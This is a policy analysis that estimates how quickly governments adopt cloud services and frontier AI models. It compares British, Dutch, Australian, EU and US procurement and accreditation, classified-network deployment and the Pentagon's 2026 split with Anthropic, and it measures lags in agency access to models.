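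British departments have no equivalent of FedRAMP to wait for. The National Cyber Security Centre publishes guidance on cloud security, and each department decides whether a service is safe enough.

By January 2025 about 55% of central government organisations reported that more than 60% of their systems ran in the cloud, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025). In the US, cloud contracts make up about 7% of planned IT spending. The two figures are not comparable, because the British one comes from a survey, counts systems instead of spending, and gives a small regulator the same weight as the tax authority. But the Home Office, one of the largest departments, has about 63% of its systems on public cloud, so small bodies do not explain the whole difference. The UK has probably moved further than the US in about 12 years,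 but nobody has measured how much further.

Easier buying through the catalogue does not by itself explain that lead, because councils, police forces and hospitals could order from G-Cloud on the same terms as central departments and are well behind. The National Health Service (NHS) in Cambridge, for example, keeps about 95% of its systems on its own premises. Central departments also had a binding rule and about £1.3 billion in dedicated cloud budgets, and digital staff make up about 6% of their workforce, against 2% in local government. The comparison can't show which of these mattered most.

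Even in central government, most moves to the cloud copied an old system onto rented machines with little redesign. Old systems still rose from 26% of the total in 2023 to 28% in 2024. Better counting may explain part of that rise, since about 15% of organisations could not estimate how many old systems they had. The Department for Work and Pensions and NHS England spend as much as 70% to 85% of their technology budgets on upkeep, close to the 79% that US agencies planned for 2025. Half of the government's digital recruitment campaigns failed in 2024, up from 22% in 2019.

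The British record therefore supports the US estimate for old systems. If an agent needs a rewritten benefits system, the forecaster should allow six to eight years, even for a department that already runs most of its systems in the cloud.

British budgeting also delays cloud adoption. Departments pay for cloud subscriptions from their yearly running-cost budgets, but they find it easier to get capital funding, which is for things they will own. Running costs made up less than half of central digital funding in the 2021 spending review, compared with 78% at similar organisations. Departments will also have to pay for AI subscriptions and metered AI use from their running-cost budgets.

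### British departments and AI

The UK and the US have swapped places on AI. US agencies got the OneGov deals, while British departments have no standard way to buy a frontier model. The UK signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, but Hill's *Why we need a Scaling State* (2026) points out that none of them lets a department buy anything. Hill works for the think tank Re:State, and the research was supported by Accenture, a consultancy that could benefit from more government AI projects. None of the three AI companies appears in G-Cloud 14 or in three other main purchasing frameworks.

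Developers can already reach the same models through their departments' existing cloud contracts. But civil servants told Re:State that their commercial teams were unsure whether buying one company's AI through another counts as a new procurement. In the US, agencies used the same route to get OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before either company had its own accreditation. At least one British department has gone to the maker directly. Computer Weekly's *Ministry of Justice's OpenAI deal paves way to sovereign AI* reports that the ministry made an agreement with OpenAI to give civil servants ChatGPT Enterprise, with an option to keep the data in the UK.

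In a 2025 Re:State survey of 1,265 civil servants, 30% said they used AI at work. Of those, 59% at least sometimes used tools their department had not provided. That is about 18% of everyone surveyed. US agencies adopted unauthorised cloud services in much the same way. A forecaster who dates the first use of AI from official purchases will therefore put it too late, perhaps by years.

Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI* reported in 2026 that only a third of departments require staff to use it. Access is also weak evidence of benefit. In late 2024 the Government Digital Service gave 20,000 officials Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A trial at the Department for Work and Pensions found a saving of 19 minutes, and the Department for Business and Trade found no conclusive evidence of a productivity gain. Hill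 concludes that how a department introduces the tool matters a great deal. The results may also differ because the departments measured different things, and people tend to overestimate their own time savings.

Agents are at an earlier stage. In January 2026 the government announced that it would develop an assistant for job seekers with Anthropic and pilot it later in the year (Think Digital Partners, *Government deepens private sector tech push with AI partnerships*, 2026). A month later the same outlet reported a survey in which three in five public organisations said old systems were already slowing their adoption of AI (*Legacy IT debt slowing AI adoption across UK public sector, research finds*).

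### The Dutch government cloud that nobody built

The Dutch parliament asked for a "cloud first" strategy in May 2010, seven months before Kundra published his plan. The cabinet judged the available commercial services too immature and too hard to secure, and in April 2011 chose to build a closed cloud for the government's own use. That cloud was never built because the ministries did not draw up a joint list of what they needed, according to the Dutch government's *Rijksbreed cloudbeleid 2022* (2022). Several ministries set up their own private clouds instead.

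In August 2022 the Dutch government allowed ministries to use public cloud services under certain conditions, more than 11 years after deciding against them. By 2020, 39% of Dutch businesses and 38% of banks were already using public cloud, according to the same letter to parliament. The figures include any business using at least one service, so they don't measure how much work had moved to the cloud. But they suggest that the market was mature enough for cautious buyers about two years before the policy changed.

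The official date is again a poor guide to actual use. A central negotiating team had been pressing Microsoft since 2019 to change its products to meet Dutch privacy requirements, and every ministry was using cloud services by 2025, when the Netherlands Court of Audit published *Dutch central government entered the cloud ill-prepared*.

Under the Dutch government's 2022 policy, each ministry carried out its own risk assessment and the minister decided whether to accept the risk. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Dark clouds are looming* (2025), ministries reported 1,588 cloud services to the auditors but could not say what type of cloud 26% of them were. Ministries had made no risk assessment for 84 of the 126 public cloud services that mattered most to their main tasks. More than half of the 126 came from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The state secretary for digitalisation accepted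 the report's main conclusion.

Dutch ministries avoided a FedRAMP-style queue partly by skipping the assessment. Ewout Irrgang, vice-president of the Netherlands Court of Audit, worried most about the US government's power to read or change Dutch data, and said of foreign governments that "if they want to, they can".

In July 2026 the Dutch government tightened its cloud policy, citing the audit and changed geopolitical relations among its reasons. *Herziening rijksbreed cloudbeleid 2026* (2026) restricts public cloud storage and processing to the European Economic Area and requires ministries to prepare for a supplier's sudden disappearance. It also advises against keeping email and documents in the public cloud, and ministries are to move out any already there. In the US, email was among the first things agencies moved to the cloud, because it was easy to move. A forecast that assumes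 adoption only increases would miss this reversal.

Ministries have until July 2030, four years, to comply. They may honour longer contracts and postpone costly migrations to a convenient point in a system's life. The cabinet provided no extra money, and the state secretary warned that the work could take longer as a result. The government's central buyers have signed an agreement with an alternative supplier, a German cloud platform, according to DutchNews.nl. But the tax administration decided to move much of its digital workplace to Microsoft's cloud, and its state secretary told parliament that no European alternative met the requirements (Digital Watch's *Dutch government criticised over reliance on Microsoft cloud*).

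Dutch agencies were using little AI before these rules. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) counted 433 systems, 167 of them experimental, that 70 government bodies were using or had used. Of the bodies, 88% had three systems or fewer. For more than half of the systems, the bodies had not weighed the benefits against the risks. The count dates from October 2024, so it misses two years of growth.

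### Australia's abandoned certificate

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence agency, used to certify cloud services for the whole federal government. By July 2020 only six providers had reached its highest grade, "protected", according to the trade site ARN. They included Amazon, Microsoft and much smaller companies such as Vault Systems.

The Australian Signals Directorate commissioned an independent review in July 2019. It stopped certifying cloud services on 2 March 2020 and closed its list of certified services on 27 July, which voided all existing certificates, according to its *Cloud services*. Agencies now decide for themselves which services to use. An outside assessor registered under a government programme reviews each provider every two years, except for top-secret services. The ministers responsible said that ending the list would open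 up the market (Australian government, *Australia's cyber security resilience boosted*, 2020).

Australia took 12 months from commissioning a review to publishing new rules, while FedRAMP took 27 months from OMB's order to issuing its first full Class C certificate under 20x. Australia was faster largely because it removed a central approval, while FedRAMP had to build a replacement. Australian agencies at least have the safeguard of an outside assessor's report, which the Dutch arrangement lacks. They still have to read it and make a decision, which US agencies have not always done carefully.

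None of this shows how much computing Australian agencies moved to the cloud. Judging by two departments, their AI use in 2026 follows the American pattern. Staff at the Department of Social Services use a government tool called GovAI, two versions of Microsoft's Copilot and a transcription service, according to the department's page on the APS AI Tracker, a website that follows agencies' public statements about AI. The department promised that a person would check all AI output and that AI would not deal directly with the public. Early in 2026 it was still working on most of the government's mandatory AI requirements, some of which were due as late as December.

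The education department has given Copilot Chat to all its staff. In April 2026 it dropped its promise that the public would not deal with a chatbot, and replaced a ban on fully automated AI output with a commitment that staff make all decisions (APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education*). Both departments adopted assistants quickly and are keeping AI out of decisions about individual cases.

### The EU's stalled certificate

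The EU set out to create a single cloud certificate valid in every member state. It adopted the Cybersecurity Act in March 2019 and gave the job to its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which published a first draft in December 2020, according to EUISS (2025), the EU's security studies institute. FedRAMP, by comparison, began operating the year after OMB made it compulsory.

Member states could not agree on who should be allowed to hold the highest grade of certificate. Some wanted to exclude suppliers subject to foreign laws such as the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities order an American company to hand over data it stores abroad, including in European data centres.

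The March 2024 draft dropped the strictest grade, "High+", but the dispute continued. Three months later officials withdrew the certificate from a meeting that was due to approve it. Several sources told Agence Europe that the European Commission had yet to explain how far each country could add its own criteria (*Adoption of European Cyber Certification Scheme postponed once again*). The draft was still on hold in May 2025, according to the industry association Eurosmart's *European Cybersecurity certification scheme for Cloud Services and compatibility with EU regulations*. In January 2026, more than five years after the first draft, the Commission proposed replacing the 2019 act that provides the certificate's legal basis (European Commission, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

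The stalemate leaves national governments to set their own rules, and most have done little. Cullen International's *Only a few national cloud schemes include sovereignty and data residency requirements* (2026) surveyed 19 EU countries. Where sovereignty rules exist, some cap shareholding by non-EU companies, some require a head office in the EU, and others require legal independence from foreign jurisdictions. The Dutch policy of July 2026 is therefore a poor model for Europe as a whole, though it shows what a government can end up doing when it takes the objection seriously.

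The EU's stalemate over the certificate also slowed cloud use less than its length suggests. Dutch ministries bought hundreds of cloud services while it lasted. A forecaster should treat the dispute as a source of restrictions and reversals that can come after an agency has adopted a product.

### When the leading models are foreign

The US record contains no sovereignty delay because US agencies bought their cloud services mainly from American companies. The strongest AI models are also American, so a forecast for a US agency can omit this delay. Forecasts for most other governments must include it, and its length depends on what data the model needs to process.

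The Dutch rules give a worked example. The last column is a judgement.

| AI use | Dutch rule since July 2026 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting from public information | Processing stays in the European Economic Area | Little delay if the vendor has computing there |
| Searching staff email and documents | Advice against keeping them in the public cloud | Delay until ministries have moved them, in 2030 or later |
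| Reading a copy of a national register | Public cloud allowed for speed and capacity | Little delay |
| Changing the source data in a national register | No management of source data in the public cloud | Needs a model on machines that the government controls |

Some of the ways governments got around the sovereignty problem for cloud work less well for AI. A ministry that only stores files on an American company's servers can encrypt them and keep the key, but a model needs unencrypted text, so the company running it can usually read that text too. Specialised chips can reduce this exposure, though the ministry still has to trust whoever set them up. A ministry can also rent ordinary servers and storage from a European company, but that company can't offer a leading American model unless the developer lets it run the model.

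Open-weight models offer governments a way to avoid American suppliers, because their developers publish the trained model and anyone can run it on their own machines. The strongest of these currently come from China, which raises the same worry about a different country. Two British departments answered parliamentary questions about Chinese open-weight models in late 2026. The Department for Work and Pensions said it does not use them (UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026)). The Foreign Office said only that it does not make them available to staff on its cloud platforms (UK Parliament's *China* (2026)). Neither explained why. A government that rules out both Chinese models and American suppliers has to accept a weaker model or wait.

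So far the UK has mostly accepted American suppliers. Every organisation in its 2025 survey used one of the same two cloud providers, presumably Amazon and Microsoft. OpenAI offers to store data in the UK, but the company remains under American law. In September 2026 a founder of the government's website warned about Britain's growing dependence on foreign AI (Koopman 2026, *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI*). Hill thinks the argument over sovereignty is already making officials reluctant to choose a supplier.

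Two considerations lower the estimate. An agency can replace one chat assistant with another quickly, so losing a foreign supplier would disrupt it less than losing its email host. And a government that finds no domestic product may buy a foreign one, as the Dutch tax administration did. This is more likely for AI than it was for cloud because of the gap between American models and the alternatives.

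For a non-US government without strict rules of its own, a forecaster can reasonably add little or no delay for assistants. Where a government takes the Dutch approach, up to four years is a fair estimate for assistants that need staff email and documents, because the Dutch gave themselves that long for the transition. It could well take longer, since they provided no money for it. For agents that change core registers, the date depends on when a government can run a good enough model on machines it controls, and these cloud programmes give no basis for estimating that.

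## Estimating the timing for classified and government-dedicated computing

By August 2014, the CIA and the other 16 US intelligence agencies had a commercial cloud for top-secret work, while the seven civilian agencies GAO was auditing had set aside 2% of their IT budgets for cloud that year. Secrecy did not make the intelligence agencies the last to adopt cloud, and it has not kept frontier AI off classified networks, where the military was already relying on Claude by early 2026. Agencies wait longer when they want more computing than those networks have and a supplier has to build it.

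### Why secret work needs its own machines

US agencies keep classified information on networks cut off from the public internet. Mazol, the deputy undersecretary of defense, said the Pentagon wants frontier models on SIPR, its network for secret information, on JWICS, which carries top-secret information, and in Special Access Programs, which restrict access further. Staff on SIPR can't open the public version of ChatGPT, so the supplier has to install each new version of a model on machines inside the network.

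Government agencies avoid sharing machines with a provider's other customers, so Amazon runs separate "regions", or groups of data centres, for them. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025) lists security standards in these regions for data handling, isolation from commercial projects and the nationality of employees. Staff also need security clearances for classified work.

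This separation limits capacity. A public cloud provider can give one customer the machines that another has stopped using, but an agency on an isolated network has only the machines already installed there. This constraint was modest for file storage but is severe for frontier models, which need large numbers of expensive chips.

### The CIA's cloud

In 2011 the heads of the intelligence agencies argued over whether to build a cloud or buy one. They could have afforded to build it, but in *The Details About the CIA's Deal With Amazon* (2014), a former official said they bought because they wanted to move quickly and keep up with commercial products. According to GAO's *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), the CIA asked suppliers to bid on installing and operating a copy of their existing public cloud on government premises. The winner had 270 days to get it running, under a contract worth up to $600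 million over four years.

Losing bidders challenged this purchase too. Microsoft and AT&T protested against the qualification rules, and the CIA rewrote them. The CIA then chose Amazon, which had priced the CIA's test scenarios at $148 million, compared with IBM's $94 million. IBM protested. GAO agreed with IBM that the CIA had adjusted one of IBM's prices without knowing how much work Amazon's price covered, and that it had relaxed a requirement to guarantee software against viruses after choosing Amazon. Amazon sued, and a federal court overturned GAO's decision.

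| Event | Date | Months since bids closed |
|---|---|---|
| Bids close | 13 July 2012 | 0 |
| CIA and Amazon agree final terms | February 2013 | 7 |
| GAO upholds IBM's protest | 6 June 2013 | 11 |
| Court rules for Amazon | 7 October 2013 | 15 |
| Press reports the cloud in service | 4 August 2014 | 25 |

The legal fight took about eight of those 25 months. The 270-day deadline, counted from the ruling, was 4 July 2014. *CIA's Amazon Private Cloud Now Online* (Sverdlik, 2014) reported the cloud in service a month later, so Amazon was at most about a month late. By comparison, the Defense Department took 63 months just to sign its department-wide cloud contract.

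Several things made the CIA faster. It bought for all 17 agencies, so they didn't each have to buy separately. Amazon was copying a product it already sold. The intelligence agencies approve their own systems to their own standards, so the CIA didn't have to wait for FedRAMP. It also had an urgent need that rivals found hard to contest. IBM withdrew its last motion after the government emphasised "its need to move forward", an IBM spokesperson told AIwire (*IBM Says Uncle to AWS on $600 Million CIA Cloud*, 2013).

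The 25 months cover only the time it took to get an approved service, not the time to reach routine use. Just before the cloud opened, the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, had picked five applications to move to it. The CIA would not discuss how extensive the cloud's capabilities were. The old systems behind the other applications may have taken as long to move as civilian ones.

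### The regions that followed

AWS says it opened its first region for sensitive unclassified work in 2011, its first top-secret region in 2014, and its secret region in 2017. The top-secret region came before the less sensitive secret region because the CIA had ordered it. Forecasters should therefore consider who is paying for a classified service before considering how secret it is.

Amazon's secret region opened on 20 November 2017 with the Defense Department's provisional approval for Impact Level 6, the level for secret data, already in place (AWS). Amazon had evidently completed the review while preparing the region, so approval added no delay. But the approval covered only some of the services, and 11 more were approved in 2018.

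Intelligence agencies could use the region immediately through the CIA's contract. Other agencies needed access to a secret network and their own contract (AWS). The Pentagon's department-wide contract came in December 2022, five years after the region opened, though its offices could sign smaller ones in the meantime. Defence companies that do secret work had to wait until June 2026, when Amazon opened a secret cloud to them (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). This delay matters for AI because agencies rely on contractors to build much of what they use.

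### When the models arrived

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave AI contracts to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Outsiders can only roughly date later events on classified networks. The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with the four companies (Biddle 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Most of the dates below come from officials' remarks.

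| Model | GenAI.mil (unclassified) | Classified systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | planned, then dropped | in use by February 2026, due out by October 2026 |
| Gemini | December 2025 | planned, no date given |
| ChatGPT | 31 August 2026 | in use by September 2026 |
| Grok | 31 August 2026 | in use by September 2026 |

The classified uses of ChatGPT and Grok were in Maven, Palantir software that the military uses in operations. Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, said on 10 September that Maven had moved off Claude "months ago" and that its users had tried Grok and newer versions of ChatGPT (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If those two models replaced Claude immediately, they were probably handling classified work before ordinary staff could use them for routine tasks such as travel forms.

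Mazol nevertheless spoke later that month as if frontier models had not yet reached the secret and top-secret networks. The two officials were probably describing different things, since a model inside Maven serves the users of one programme, while Mazol wants models across whole networks. A forecast for classified AI therefore needs separate dates for adoption within a single programme and across whole networks, and only the former has happened.

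### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 with only Gemini and said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. OpenAI announced its part on 9 February 2026, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. By 16 June it expected to launch in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). ChatGPT went live on 31 August, just under seven months after the announcement. This is the best available measure of how long a model takes to get through security testing and onto an existing platform. In June, OpenAI expected to launch in about three weeks, but it took 11.

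The approved version of ChatGPT also has fewer features than the commercial one. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reported that it began with chat, files, projects and custom versions of ChatGPT, with other features to come. Grok and ChatGPT both cleared Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive unclassified data.

Staff adopted the platform quickly. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 1.5 million daily users in June. Mazol counted only about 500,000 near-daily users in September, so the 1.5 million were more likely everyone who had tried the platform. Mazol's total for September was 1.7 million. On these figures, the platform gained about 250,000 users a month in its first six months and about 60,000 a month over the next three, which may be because most of the people who wanted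 a chatbot already had one. But if the department's AI chief was right that more than 2 million people used the platform in one week that September, growth did not slow.

Frequent use doesn't mean that the platform has changed how people work. One official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. The official could not call GenAI.mil from other software, build agents or connect it to an inbox. Staff had built 100,000 agents on the platform by April, so the official probably meant agents that can act in other programs. The time comparison is one person's estimate of their own productivity, but the account fits the pattern in civilian agencies, which get assistants long before they can connect them to records.

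### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon began removing Claude, a frontier model it had already bought, approved and deployed. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. In negotiations over how the Pentagon could deploy Claude, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for all lawful purposes.

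The talks failed, and around the end of February the department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. It also dropped the plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, permanently blocked one set of measures but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026)). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding that the department had sufficient grounds to see a national-security risk in keeping Claude in its systems (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further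 review.

The court cases are of limited use to a forecaster because even a complete victory for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to use Claude again. They matter more to defence contractors, whom the designation bars from using Claude in Pentagon work, and to other agencies. Amazon added a new Claude model to its government cloud five days after Lin's ruling, and Anthropic still expected to offer its models on classified networks, presumably outside the Pentagon.

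Michael said that 90% of classified work had moved to other models by 10 September and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. If the rest did move by then, the department replaced its main classified model in about seven months. Homeland Security has spent more than ten years replacing its fingerprint database. Swapping a model was quicker because Palantir's software and the data around the model could stay in place. This is a reason to expect less lock-in from AI agents than from Microsoft's security upgrade, at least where the agents run on another company's software. But Michael was defending the department's side of the dispute, and he gave no measure of whether the replacements work as well, though he said Maven's users preferred ChatGPT and found Grok faster.

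Purchasing and accreditation delays would not have predicted this reversal, so a forecast has to allow for it separately. The Pentagon expelled one of four suppliers within 14 months of signing them. That is about one expulsion for every four years a company spends as a supplier, or 25% a year, but a single case is weak evidence of the true rate, and 10% would be as defensible. The risk applies mainly to forecasts about a named model. It hardly changes when the Pentagon will have some frontier model in use, because the department now buys from several companies. Michael called its earlier reliance on a single model a mistake regardless of the dispute.

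### Building data centres for government AI

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, is already worried about the shortage of computing. Harper reported that at a conference in September 2026, Stanley called for using models of the right size for each job to cut the cost of running them. The existing machines would then handle more work, but many users would get something less than a frontier model.

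Amazon has made the largest public commitment to add capacity. In November 2025 it said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers, across its top-secret, secret and unclassified government regions. It plans to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts, somewhat more than a large nuclear reactor produces, and to begin construction in 2026. In August 2026 Amazon and the chip maker Nvidia announced plans for federal "AI factories" with 100,000 AI chips (Edwards (2026), in *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*). If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling, the factories would draw 0.2 gigawatts, roughly 15% of the capacity Amazon announced in 2025.

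Because Amazon is paying, agencies don't have to ask Congress for construction money. They will still need money to use the machines, although Amazon has offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits, according to Konkel. Amazon's planned investment is "up to $50 billion," so it can build less if agencies buy less than expected.

The timeline below assumes that Amazon breaks ground at the end of 2026, the latest date that fits its plan. The two years for buildings and power are a guess. The other two durations come from the CIA's contract and ChatGPT's route onto GenAI.mil.

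| Step | Time allowed | Finished | Would a cloud customer wait for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | | November 2025 | No |
| Breaking ground | 13 months | December 2026 | No |
| Buildings and power | 2 years | December 2028 | No |
| Installing and starting the chips | 9 months | September 2029 | Only in cases like the CIA's |
| Approving a model to run on them | 7 months | April 2030 | Yes |

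The total is 53 months, of which only the last seven resemble the approvals that delayed ordinary cloud services. An agency that rents from a public cloud normally pays for machines that are already running. Even the CIA, which had to wait for installation, got a copy of a working product on premises the government already had.

The estimated date depends heavily on the assumptions. If Amazon broke ground in January 2026 and obtained approval while it installed the chips, as it did for the secret region, agencies could start using the machines in October 2028. If the power connection takes two years longer than assumed, the date moves to April 2032. Faster approval could save seven months at most. Amazon will probably open the capacity in stages, so some agencies should get machines well before the last building is finished. It could also put chips into its existing data centres.

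Agencies can start using frontier models on classified networks before any of this is ready, as Maven's users have. When a supplier adds a model to an accredited classified cloud, a forecaster can allow six to 12 months from the decision, since ChatGPT took seven months to reach GenAI.mil and the CIA's whole cloud took ten months after the court ruling. Assistants for everyone on the secret network could plausibly arrive in 2027, although Mazol gave no date and the shortage of computing may limit their use. A reasonable central estimate is 2029 or 2030 for work that needs the new data centres, such as running many agents all day on secret data.

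## Measuring how far civilian agencies have adopted AI so far

Civilian agencies could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through an approved service one day after the company released them to the public in July 2026. In 2023, the wait for GPT-4 was four and a half months. Suppliers have almost eliminated this delay, at least on their fastest route, but agencies have been slower to use the models. In the government's latest list of AI uses, nearly 60% of those with a known status were at the pilot stage or earlier. At the end of 2025, about a fifth of public employees used AI frequently.

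### From public release to an approved service

The table gives the first date on which civilian agencies could get each model through a cloud service with FedRAMP approval.

| Model | Public release | Date and route for civilian agencies | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 1 August 2023, Microsoft's commercial cloud | 4.6 months |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 12 August 2024, Microsoft's government cloud | 3 months |
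| Gemini | December 2023 | March 2025, Google's cloud | about 15 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 23 May 2025, Amazon's government cloud | 11 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | November 2025, Amazon's government cloud | 1 to 2 months |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 10 July 2026, ChatGPT Enterprise | 1 day |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026, Amazon's government cloud | none |

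Some rows are less certain than others. Microsoft (2023) announced the approval that covers GPT-4, and Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, Approved as a Service within the FedRAMP High* (2024) gives the date for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o lag is probably an upper limit, because Microsoft's commercial cloud was already approved and may have carried the model sooner. The Gemini row is the least certain because it measures the wait for the whole product family, and by March 2025 Google was selling newer versions than the one it had released in December 2023. The date for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025). Google seems to have had Claude approved on its own cloud about seven weeks earlier, which would cut the Claude lag to nine months.

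For Sonnet 4.5, added in November 2025 (AWS, 2025), and Fable 5.1, the date is when Amazon offered the model in GovCloud, its region for government and regulated customers. Approval of the model can come later. Amazon added OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to GovCloud on 3 June 2026, but according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), the models were approved for high-impact systems on 25 June. An agency that needed that approval had to wait another 22 days, so the lags for the two Claude models could be a few weeks too short.

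The lag has shrunk largely because the three most recent models, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5.1, joined services that FedRAMP had already approved. Vendors no longer need permission to add models to those services. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were each among their maker's first models to be approved, and they took between 4.6 and 15 months. GPT-4o took three months, partly because OpenAI released it late in the review that led to the first approval of Microsoft's AI service in its government cloud. A company new to government should still expect to wait many months.

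Agencies that insist on a government-only cloud have seen less improvement. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Offers OpenAI’s GPT-4 Model to US Government Customers* (2023) reported on 7 June that customers of Azure Government, Microsoft's separate cloud for agencies, could use GPT-4. At first they reached it through Microsoft's commercial cloud. The service opened inside Azure Government only in February 2024, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI service is now available in Azure Government* (2024), and FedRAMP approved it there that August, 17 months after GPT-4's release. A forecaster could therefore defend a lag of three, five, 11 or 17 months for GPT-4 alone.

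Since then the government-only route has not improved steadily. GPT-4o took three months to reach Azure Government. In April 2026, according to Microsoft, the newest OpenAI model listed there was GPT-5.1, which had been on public sale since November 2025. By the end of April, agencies could get GPT-5.5 directly from OpenAI.

### One model, four dates

Suppliers offered the same three GPT-5.6 models in several places within two months, which shows how much the route matters. The models are Sol, Terra and Luna, and Sol is the most capable.

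| Event | Date | Days after public release |
|---|---|---|
| Federal customers get all three in ChatGPT Enterprise | 10 July 2026 | 1 |
| Health department (HHS) staff get access | late July | 12 to 22 |
| Terra and Luna reach Amazon's GovCloud | 24 August | 46 |
| All three reach Azure Government | 9 September | 62 |

The first two dates come from an OpenAI spokesperson and an unnamed source who spoke to Kelley. Kelley's article appeared on 4 August, so a forecaster who used its publication date as the date of availability would be off by 25 days. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) does not include Sol. Agencies that wanted Sol on a government-only cloud had to wait for Microsoft, which released it there with a service for building agents, according to Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026).

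A likely reason the government clouds took six to nine weeks longer than ChatGPT Enterprise is that the supplier has to install and test each model on a separate set of machines, and has fewer customers there to pay for the work. Accreditation probably does not explain the delay, since the same FedRAMP rules on adding models apply to all of them.

The one-day figure also slightly understates the government's delay. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration reviewed the models before OpenAI could release them to everyone. OpenAI had shown them to selected partners in late June, about two weeks before agencies got them. The review also delayed private firms, so if such reviews become normal, the measured lag will stay close to zero even when agencies get models later than they otherwise would have.

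Fable 5.1's lag of zero has a similar weakness. The date comes from AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's new frontier model is now available* (2026), but Amazon's commercial customers had had access to the previous version, Fable 5, since June (AWS (2026)). Fable 5.1 was the first Fable model in GovCloud, so agencies waited about 12 weeks for a model of that class, which is usually the more useful measure for forecasting.

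The most recent addition came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic opened Claude Mythos 5.2 to government security teams in GovCloud. Only teams that Anthropic has verified can use it, according to the company's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). Some of the strongest models may reach agencies this way from now on, quickly but for a small group, so a single adoption date will not cover both a department's security team and the rest of the department.

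Nearly all of these dates mark when an agency could have started using AI. Only the HHS date marks when an agency gave a model to its staff, and nobody has published how many of them opened it.

### The government's inventory of AI uses

Since 2020 the White House has required agencies to list their AI uses, and OMB combines the lists once a year. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported that OMB published the combined list for 2025 on 14 April 2026, with 3,611 entries.

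Brookings counted 41 agencies with entries, up from 21 in 2023, and found 69% more uses than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the same total but counts 56 agencies and reports growth of 105%, from 1,757 uses in 2024. Growth of 69% implies about 2,140 uses that year. OMB's first count for 2024 was probably incomplete, and agencies added to it later. If so, 69% is the better figure. It is also close to the 70% in Sanders and Schneier's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026). The extra 15 agencies in Government Executive's count may have filed a return without listing any individual use.

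Brookings attributes some of the growth to clearer instructions from OMB, which would lead agencies to report uses they already had. It thinks much of the remaining growth is real.

Five large agencies have held more than half of the entries in each of the three years. The gap between large and small agencies is widening:

| Size of agency | Agencies reporting in 2025 | Average uses, 2024 | Average uses, 2025 |
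|---|---|---|---|
| Large (15,000 staff or more) | 13 | 114 | 211 |
| Midsize (1,000 to 14,999) | 17 | 32 | 48 |
| Small (under 1,000) | 11 | 4 | 5 |

Large agencies have more programmes in which to use AI, so some difference is expected. But their average also grew faster, rising 85% in a year, compared with 50% for midsize agencies and 25% for small ones. The government-wide total mostly reflects 13 departments, so a forecast for a typical agency should start from the midsize row.

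#### How many uses are running

Brookings found that nearly 60% of uses with a known status were at the pilot stage or earlier. Global Government Forum reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611 uses. The other half had not reached the pilot stage, had ended or had no clear status. Agencies therefore had at most about 1,500 uses in full operation, and fewer if many entries had no status.

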